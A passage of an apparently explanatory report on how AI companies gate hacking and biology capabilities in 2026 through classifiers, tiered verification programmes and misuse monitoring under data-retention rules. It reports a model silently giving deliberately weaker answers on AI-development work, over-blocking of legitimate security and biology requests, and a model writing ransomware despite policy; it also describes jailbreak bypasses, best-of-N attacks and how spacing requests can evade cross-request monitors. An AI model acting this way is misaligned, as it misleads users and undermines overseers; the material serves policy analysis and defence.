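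If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, also checks the exchange. The system then combines their raw scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either one alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

| Design | Computing, compared with the older design | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
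|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

A serious breach here means an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The refusal rate for the final version comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded what it would have blocked. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of what it received.

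The new design saves a lot of computing. If the older design added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%. The improvement in security is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final version and found one serious breach. At the older design's rate, they would have been expected to find three or four, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though experts working outside the reward scheme found some for the two-stage design without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

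Scientists can also face a much higher refusal rate than the 0.05% average. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Fable and Mythos

The research classifiers covered a narrow range of questions about weapons. Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, needed much broader ones that covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through distillation.

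Anthropic gave approved defenders a version of Mythos 5 without the blocks on hacking. It also planned a version for approved biologists that would drop the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the ones on hacking. The company can therefore set restrictions by subject and give customers the one dangerous ability they need without the others.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to bypass the classifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to bypass them and made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing period.

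Amazon researchers soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Their report led to the US order that took both models off the market. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things, and argued that the trick had unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the trick in more than 99% of cases but flagged customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

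A shared scale might have helped the company and the government agree on how serious the bypass was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on how much it adds to existing tools.

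Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic disclosed this restriction in one paragraph of the 319-page system card. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers, developers and policy experts were objecting to it on social media within hours of the launch. Critics felt that a tool should either do what it is asked or tell the user that it won't. The objection is strong, because users who don't know about a restriction may rely on a bad answer instead of trying another product or asking for an exemption.

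### Complaints about blocked work

Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said at launch that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the system might divert some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. By September, the system's interventions had become a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly for this reason.

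The fallback also made Fable harder to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test that used harmless exam questions, warns that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. Any measured error rate may therefore soon be out of date.

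Anthropic narrowed the biology blocks first. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise blocks would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. This reduced biology fallbacks to Opus by about 85%, mostly helping students, doctors and people with everyday medical questions. Professional researchers gained little because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

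In September, Fable 5.1 reduced interventions over hacking in Claude Code by about 60% per session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of this to new rules that let customers use Fable to find software flaws but not to write code that exploits them. Some of the requests the classifier used to block were ambiguous ones that Anthropic had decided to allow, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Fable 5.1 still passed several kinds of security work to Opus, including penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission.

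Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, the difference between their test scores gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific computing, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The first gap is large enough for a programmer to notice, but the second may be due to chance.

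### The same price for both versions

Anthropic charges the same for Fable and Mythos. This table lists prices per million tokens. "Cached input" is text that the model has already processed and reuses.

| Version | Launch in 2026 | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | More than $20 | More than $100 | – |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | $10 | $50 | $1 |
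| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |

The September change saves more than it appears to, because software agents read the same material repeatedly. Anthropic estimated that the change cut the cost of typical work by about 25%, and of some work by agents by up to 45%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced a faster mode of both models at twice the normal price.

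Because Fable and Mythos have the same price, Anthropic earns nothing extra per token by approving a customer for Mythos. This gives it less incentive to approve people too freely than if Mythos cost more, though it still gains if approval brings in customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that it was unclear at the June launch whether customers paid Fable's price for an answer that came from Opus.

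### OpenAI's three levels

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5 at three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the levels respond to the same request. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw in web software, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered a safer alternative, such as a tool to check whether a system has the flaw. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, the level for vetted defenders, wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on.

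The user then asked for the attack to be run against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and suggested ways to check for the flaw without attacking. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built a tool for attacking live targets and proved that it worked on the test server.

The middle level resembles Mythos, because OpenAI keeps the same model and relaxes the classifiers. OpenAI still blocks requests to steal passwords, install malicious software or attack other people's systems. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse less. It didn't intend this version to be much more capable, and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every hacking test. GPT-5.5-Cyber customers mainly gain permission to do more with abilities that GPT-5.5 already has.

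An intermediate level is useful because most defenders never need to attack a live system. They can check code, study malicious software and test repairs without OpenAI's most permissive model. At the top level, OpenAI depends heavily on knowing its customers, since a request to attack a website looks the same whether or not the user owns the site. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* reports that early partners used the model to automate practice attacks on infrastructure and confirm serious flaws.

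OpenAI has kept a separate model for cybersecurity, which Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2 lists as "GPT-6 Cyber". OpenAI also has a separate model for biology, GPT-Rosalind, whereas Anthropic gives approved biologists Mythos with looser biology safeguards. Both companies use two-stage classifiers for biology, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage flags any conversation about biology, while Anthropic's flags attempts to get round the safeguards. A topic filter is harder to evade by disguising a request's purpose, but it also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

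Google has published much less about selling one model at several levels. Its best-known restricted release in biology was AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. When Google DeepMind launched it in May 2024, researchers could use it only through a website that returned predictions, though the company released the code and weights later.

### Selling the result instead of the model

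Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, also gives customers only finished results, and they never prompt Mythos themselves. To work on a suggested repair, a customer opens Claude Code, which runs on the models they already have permission to use. A person has to approve every patch. Anthropic charges its standard rates for these scans, with no extra fee.

Anthropic is also working with security companies that want to build Mythos into their own products. A hospital using such a product might get a security alert or a patch that Mythos wrote, but it couldn't ask Mythos to write an attack. This could bring the model's defensive abilities to many organisations that would never apply for access to Mythos.

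OpenAI's Codex Security does similar work. It looks for realistic ways to attack a program, confirms suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches for a person to review. It is less closed than Claude Security because users can also run it inside OpenAI's ordinary coding tools, where they instruct a model directly.

Customers can still influence the model without a chat box, because they supply the code, which can contain hidden instructions for the model. Anthropic says it and its partners check that Mythos stays within its assigned task. A patch also contains information about the flaw it repairs, since anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what changed.

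The bigger limitation is that each product does only what its designers planned. A scanner can't help a specialist who needs to prove that an attacker could exploit a flaw, or a team investigating an ongoing break-in. They need to direct the model themselves, so they need something like Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Providing finished results also works less well in biology. A software patch is mostly useful for repairing software, but a newly designed molecule could be a medicine or a poison, so the company would have to check the result as carefully as the request.

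## Who gets the less restricted version, and what must they agree to?

Security specialists who want to direct Claude Mythos themselves, for example to stage a practice attack on a hospital's login page, must join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or work for an organisation that has joined. The programme loosens the hacking safeguards for approved customers.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in April 2026 with a single level that covered only some Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels, all of which include Mythos. Members of Project Glasswing, the earlier scheme for defenders of critical software, moved to the highest level without a new review for current models.

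### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the process as of early December. An applicant signs in to a verification portal and chooses to apply as an individual or an organisation. Individuals show a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and only an owner or administrator may apply for them.

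The applicant then describes its security work, chooses a level, attests that it has certain security controls, and accepts the terms. Applicants cannot edit an application after submitting it. If an applicant qualifies only for a lower level, Anthropic grants that level while it reviews the rest of the request. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

The middle level takes its name from red teams, groups that imitate attackers in order to test an organisation's defences.

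| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, studying malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight software and bank transfer networks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations authorised to test such systems |
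| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, frequently replaced credentials | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on, and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Red Team applicants must also prove that attacking systems is their job. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work. An in-house team needs proof of its employer's security programme, such as an independent audit, and confirmation that someone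 with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government. An applicant, even one that runs a power grid, must show that it has permission to attack such systems and explain which tasks it can't do with Red Team Access.

The hospital's own security staff would therefore probably get Defense Access. If the hospital hires an outside firm to test its login page by attacking it, the firm has to apply for Red Team Access and then get a second approval to use Mythos for a client.

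### What each term is for

Approval changes only the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full. This addresses the risk that a customer vetted for one dangerous ability will use another. Anthropic can enforce much of the policy automatically by leaving its other classifiers on.

Some hacking is also forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes joining the programme in April, when Anthropic warned that writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) was still forbidden. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some for Helton anyway. This was one person's test under the old scheme, but it shows why a written rule still needs either a block or monitoring for violations.

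Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The clause covers applicants who fooled the reviewers and customers whose behavior changed after approval. It is the easiest term to enforce because Anthropic controls the servers, but it also makes access hard for customers to rely on. A hospital's security team, for example, could lose its best tool while investigating a break-in.

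By default, customers may use the programme only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure. Without this rule, one approved company could sell access to hundreds of unapproved ones. Anthropic distinguishes three ways of serving clients, and each service or product needs its own approval:

- **Managed service.** The approved firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed, such as a report or repaired code. Anthropic accepts applications.
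- **Constrained product.** Clients use something built on the model, such as a scanner, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products only.
- **Unconstrained product.** Clients can write their own instructions or read the model's answers directly. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications.

In a managed service, clients use the model through a professional, who can turn down a suspicious job. A constrained product relies on software to do this screening, so its safety depends on how well the firm designed that software.

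A firm offering a managed service must sign an extra contract, the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. In the October version of the rules, Anthropic also asked the firm to confirm six security commitments and name the company officer who signed off. These terms make somebody answerable if the firm has lied and give Anthropic clear grounds for removing it. Violations are harder to detect than to punish. Anthropic might notice an account approved for internal use sending code from a dozen unrelated companies, but would probably miss an employee who occasionally ran a request for a friend.

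### Logins and keys

Anyone who steals an approved account gets the less restricted version without being vetted. One common method is phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into entering a password and a one-time code. Phishing-resistant login, such as with a physical security key, prevents this because the key works only on the genuine site.

Software has a similar weakness. A program usually identifies itself to Anthropic with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Developers sometimes leave these keys in files that other people can read, and whoever finds a key that never expires can keep using it. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes a replacement in which the customer's own identity system confirms a program's identity and Anthropic issues the program a short-lived credential limited to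 certain uses.

Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access customers can use API keys that last up to seven days. After that, they must replace keys with phishing-resistant login. In Anthropic's developer console, the two higher levels already require customers to turn off API keys.

Anthropic's console enforces these login rules by keeping a group of users inactive until their settings comply. It also enforces the user limits, and a company that exceeds its limit loses access in all its groups until it is back within the limit. For background checks and company-owned devices, Anthropic relies on what the applicant attests. It could ask for records or send an auditor, but checking every customer that way would be slow and expensive.

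### OpenAI's Daybreak levels

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber now has two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. It differs most from Anthropic's programme in which models the lower level covers. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, while OpenAI says Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red.

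Blue also adds little help with advanced attacks. The Stack reports OpenAI's results on requests that included bypassing logins and combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is reserved for Red customers, completed 95.0%. A criminal mistakenly approved for Blue would therefore gain very little help of this kind, so a light check is easier to justify for Blue than for Red, where a mistake is far more serious.

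OpenAI requires more of individuals than Anthropic does. OpenAI's individual users need a paid plan, an identity check and at least one physical security key, and existing users were given until 1 October to comply. OpenAI also turns off password login and ordinary email recovery for these accounts, so someone who loses all their keys may be locked out permanently.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check for organisations, run by the identity company Persona and followed by OpenAI's own review. Red customers must use single sign-on. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered its newest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a small number of approved customers. These customers need a separate approval on top of Red, and by default their software can connect only from internet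 addresses on a list kept by OpenAI, so a stolen key would not work from the thief's own computer.

Reduced refusals are off until an administrator enables them, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also switch them on. This limits the damage from carelessness, since an employee doing ordinary work keeps the standard safeguards.

Daybreak access covers only a firm's internal work. A firm that wants to use it for clients must go through a separate partner programme. OpenAI warns that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. Without that warning, a sales team would be tempted to promise Red to a big customer.

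Training may add a little protection. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should keep it out of another company's network during a legitimate test, but a user could still lie about which systems they are allowed to test.

### Programmes for biologists

Access to biology capabilities is narrower and less developed. Biologists who want the less restricted version of Mythos must join the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic set up with the US government. The programme had enrolled its first participants by September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations.

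OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations that want to use its general models to describe themselves and their proposed work. It directs those that need OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to a separate application. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement, and OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security before admitting them.

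These OpenAI programmes are for organisations, whereas an independent security researcher can join Daybreak Blue as an individual. One justification for requiring an organisation is that a laboratory has biosafety procedures a company can ask about, while a person working alone may have none. But the requirement also excludes a scientist between jobs who only wants to analyse published data.

### Is this like opening a bank account?

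Helton compares the Cyber Verification Program with the three parts of American banks' legal duty to know their customers. Banks confirm a customer's identity before opening an account, and Anthropic similarly asks for ID. Banks learn a customer's normal activity so that they notice anything unusual, much as Anthropic's safeguards flag suspicious requests. Banks also examine riskier customers more closely, as Anthropic now does at its higher levels.

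The comparison with banks works well for identification. An approved user who attacks somebody has already given the company their name, which should deter some attackers and help investigators find others. The comparison works less well for spotting unusual activity. A bank can often check whether a payment makes sense for a particular shop or factory, but a penetration tester's normal work, such as writing a working exploit, looks like a crime.

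Identity checks also depend on people being truthful. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing The New York Times, describes users who evaded geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off because of their behavior, without knowing whether they were trying to make a pathogen.

The law differs more sharply between banks and AI companies. Helton notes that US legislation made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money, and that "willful blindness" was no defence. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of their own rules, and Helton couldn't tell whether Anthropic wanted to prevent harm or protect itself from lawsuits. Either motive could produce the same form, but a company worried mainly about lawsuits would care more about having a record of the check than about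 whether it caught anyone.

A customer refused by one bank will face similar checks at others, but someone Anthropic refuses can download an open-weight model without showing ID. That model may be less capable.

### Who finds it hardest to qualify?

Large companies find the paperwork easier because they already have audits, certified staff and managed devices. A young company may have excellent testers but none of the documents. OpenAI tells organisations that want Red to contact their account representative, which probably favours established customers.

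Both companies have tried to reduce this bias. Anthropic said in July that its Cyber Verification Program is free to join, and the program's route for small testing firms doesn't require an expensive accreditation. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security through a fund announced in August. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers, but doesn't guarantee that applicants will get it. Credits and subsidies help with usage bills, but they don't help a new firm that lacks a year of trading history to qualify.

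When deciding who gets access, Anthropic considers the laws of the organisation's country, the risk that somebody will divert the model's abilities to another use, and the risk that a government will force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Security keys can't protect against a government that forces approved employees to log in, so Anthropic has a reason to consider the country as well as the company. However, the rule can exclude an honest hospital because of what its government might do, which the hospital can't control. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad.

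Independent researchers can get some access. AppSec Santa (2026) describes one whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover writing exploits. Independent researchers sometimes need an exploit to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious. A researcher with a registered business and a recent CVE credit in the business's name might qualify for Red Team Access, though meeting the listed conditions doesn't guarantee approval. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym have to give Anthropic their real identity.

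### Two companies decide who gets the best tools

Axios called selective access a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. A firm that waits two months for approval may lose clients to one approved in two days.

Anthropic also competes with some of these firms, because it sells a code scanner. When the expanded programme opened in October, that scanner had been running on Mythos for more than six weeks. Anthropic was already working with selected security partners, but it wasn't yet reviewing applications from other customers who wanted to build one. There is a good safety reason to start with a product that Anthropic controls completely. The delay also gave its scanner an advantage over products from firms that weren't selected as partners. Outsiders can't tell how much safety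 and commercial advantage each influenced the decision.

Anthropic and OpenAI can argue that somebody has to decide who gets access, and that published criteria are fairer than the private invitations they replaced. A firm rejected by one programme can also apply to the other. These are reasonable arguments for letting the companies screen applicants, but not for giving them the final word on their own decisions. An independent body could hear complaints from rejected applicants, especially the companies' competitors, without taking over the technical review.

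### When an approved account goes wrong

Vetting can't make every account safe, and wider access means more accounts to protect. Suppose 200 organisations each fill all 75 of their Red Team places, for a total of 15,000 users. If one user in a thousand loses control of an account each year, attackers get 15 accounts a year. If better login security prevented nine in ten of those thefts, one or two a year would still succeed, and a single account might be enough to develop a serious attack.

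Phishing-resistant login doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a computer where the user is already logged in, or if the user is the attacker. Managed devices reduce the risk of a takeover, while background checks and limits on team size reduce the risk from insiders. None of these controls can identify a trusted employee who decides to misuse the model for the first time.

The companies therefore need to keep monitoring customers after approving them. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. Anthropic requires most members to let it store their data for this monitoring.

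## How can a company watch for misuse when customers demand privacy?

Anthropic wants to keep customers' prompts and its models' responses so it can spot misuse that unfolds over days or across several accounts. But many business customers have promised their own clients that no outside company will hold that information.

### Attacks that no single request reveals

Safety classifiers that check one exchange at a time miss attacks whose individual steps look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

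Other attacks depend on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request in the hope that one gets through. If each version had a 0.5% chance (an invented figure), 300 versions would give the attacker a 78% chance of at least one success. A company could catch the crudest attempts by counting blocked requests, without keeping any text. But counting would fail if the attacker used many accounts, or split the attack into harmless-looking pieces that the classifier wouldn't block.

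Stolen logins are also hard to spot. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials. Each of a thief's requests can look ordinary on its own, so the monitor has to compare them with the account's usual activity.

### Why some customers refuse storage

Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for zero data retention because strict rules often limit who may see their information, such as unpublished financial results, medical records or clients' legal correspondence. An AI company's staff lack the training and clearance that these organizations' own staff have to read it. A firm that lets another company store such data may also have to notify all its customers and change its contracts with them.

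Software companies have similar concerns. Their code is often their most valuable property, and some also handle other firms' data. Snowflake, for example, told Anthropic that it promises confidentiality to every customer.

Even a trustworthy AI company can't fully protect data it has stored, because a hacker can steal it and a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* cites The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, in which a court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never kept their data. This protection is the strongest argument for zero retention, because a promise to handle data carefully can't provide it.

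### The June rule

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began storing all requests to the models and their answers for 30 days on every platform. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) told business buyers that this overrode any zero-retention agreement they had negotiated, with no way to opt out. Customers could limit this by turning on storage only in the workspaces that used the new models. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

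By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored data. If an automated system flagged an exchange as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. Under its general policy, Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys and get a record of who had accessed their data.

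Forrester also noted that a recent White House order used the same 30-day period, which made safety monitoring and possible government access look related. In CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*, an Anthropic spokesperson denied any connection. The denial is plausible because the order concerns companies showing new models to the government before release, not handing over customers' conversations.

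### How many customers stayed away?

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI models reason, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. Microsoft sells Fable through its own cloud but limited its employees' use of the model over data retention, according to a headline carried in TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no number.

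Mowshowitz says Anthropic discusses Fable's retention problems on page 49 of its S-1. He partly blames these problems for the slower growth in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion.

The best independent evidence comes from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* cites Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, as saying that retention rules had hampered Fable's adoption. The article attributes the rules to the Trump administration, which contradicts Anthropic's account. Ramp also found that businesses were soon spending more on Opus 5, which Anthropic launched in late July, than on Fable. Eligible customers could use Opus 5 with zero data retention, but it was also cheaper, and the US government had taken Fable off the market for part of June, so the comparison can't show how much the retention rules mattered.

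The rule therefore almost certainly lost Anthropic some sales, but nobody outside the company can tell how many. Anthropic could estimate the number by checking whether customers with zero-retention contracts adopted Fable more slowly than similar customers without them.

### Moving the records to the customer

OpenAI announced on 19 August that it would keep offering zero retention, and Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic planned to soften its data retention rule. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reports that the company had spent months developing an alternative with customers in regulated industries, so competition may have sped up work that was already under way.

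Anthropic announced that alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Its software still looks across many requests for signs of hacking, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. Customers can choose to keep the records in their own cloud account, hold the encryption keys, and have Anthropic's review fully automated. Alerts then go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

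Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers who store the records pay their cloud provider for storage and for moving the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they also need people to investigate the alerts. More than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks, helped design the system. Banks of that size already have a security team on duty, but a small law firm may not have anyone to read the alerts in time to stop an attack.

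Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable. The technology newsletter Stratechery described the "hated" storage policy as "entirely removed in the meantime", but this was true only for those customers. By late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* limited the exemption to customers' internal business applications, though certain products built on Claude could offer it to their own business customers. The exemption covered Fable but not Mythos. The live classifiers kept running, and Anthropic could withdraw the exemption, for example in response to misuse.

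*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November, letting customers try an unfinished version. Business customers could then keep the records on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). The June rule remained the default for everyone else.

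| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who holds the keys | Who can read a flagged exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | With Anthropic or a cloud reseller | Eligible customers can add their own | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's temporary exemption | Not stored | – | Nobody, once the model has answered |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with every option on | The customer's cloud account | Customer | Customer's staff |
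| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Customer | Customer's staff |

Reports differ on how long customers must keep the records. PYMNTS reported in August that the 30-day minimum would remain, but The Stack reported in September that customers could apply their own retention policies. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic hadn't disclosed how far back its software checks. Suppose it raises an alert after ten suspicious requests. An attacker could avoid the alert by sending one request every four days if the software checks the past 30 days, or one a day if it checks only the past week.

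### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also uses software to look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the records stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the software finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the underlying text if it appeals.

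US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse images, so even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps any image its software flags as possible abuse and has a person check it.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models from particular customers, after giving them written notice. It can then store their data in encrypted form, without human review unless the law requires it. It can instead use "Safety Retention", which lets its staff read exchanges that its classifiers flag, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". These terms aren't specific to hacking models, but OpenAI could use them to monitor customers of its more permissive ones, such as GPT-6 Cyber.

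OpenAI's promise of zero retention is therefore less firm than its August announcement suggested. Anthropic applies one default to a whole class of models, which buyers can plan for, whereas OpenAI can focus on the customers that worry it. But OpenAI's customers can't be sure their terms will last, and the written notice gives a dishonest customer a chance to stop or go elsewhere.

### Buying through a cloud company

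When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic may not hold the records. Anthropic's June policy states that data from Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling AI models, stays with Amazon, and that data from Google's equivalent stays with Google. But Amazon's launch announcement, quoted in the forum thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, warned customers that their data would leave Amazon's "data and security boundary". The two statements conflict, unless the arrangement changed after launch. If data does go to Anthropic, a bank that has approved Amazon but not Anthropic to store its data might not be allowed to use the model.

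Separate storage can also make monitoring harder. An attacker could split an attack between an Amazon account and a Google account, and software that examined each cloud separately would find only part of it. To connect the two accounts, Anthropic would need to compare the records, or at least the alerts, from both.

The same problem arises when a software company builds Claude into its own product. Cognition, which sells AI agents that write software, said that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards its customers' data and identities would always stay with Cognition. That protects customers' privacy, but Cognition would have to work out which customer was behind a suspicious request.

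### What did the compromise give up?

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may work better than the June rule against stolen logins, because a bank can ask an employee whether they sent strange requests at three in the morning, while an Anthropic reviewer would have to contact the bank to find out. The same advantage applies when an employee misuses the model or an AI agent exceeds its instructions, as long as somebody at the bank reads the alert.

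The new system is weaker if the customer is dishonest, because the alert goes to the attacker. OpenAI's design handles this better, since OpenAI learns the type and severity of the problem even though it can't read the text. Anthropic could copy this feature without seeing any confidential material. The feature would also help against an attacker who uses stolen accounts at five different companies, each of which would otherwise see only its own share of the evidence.

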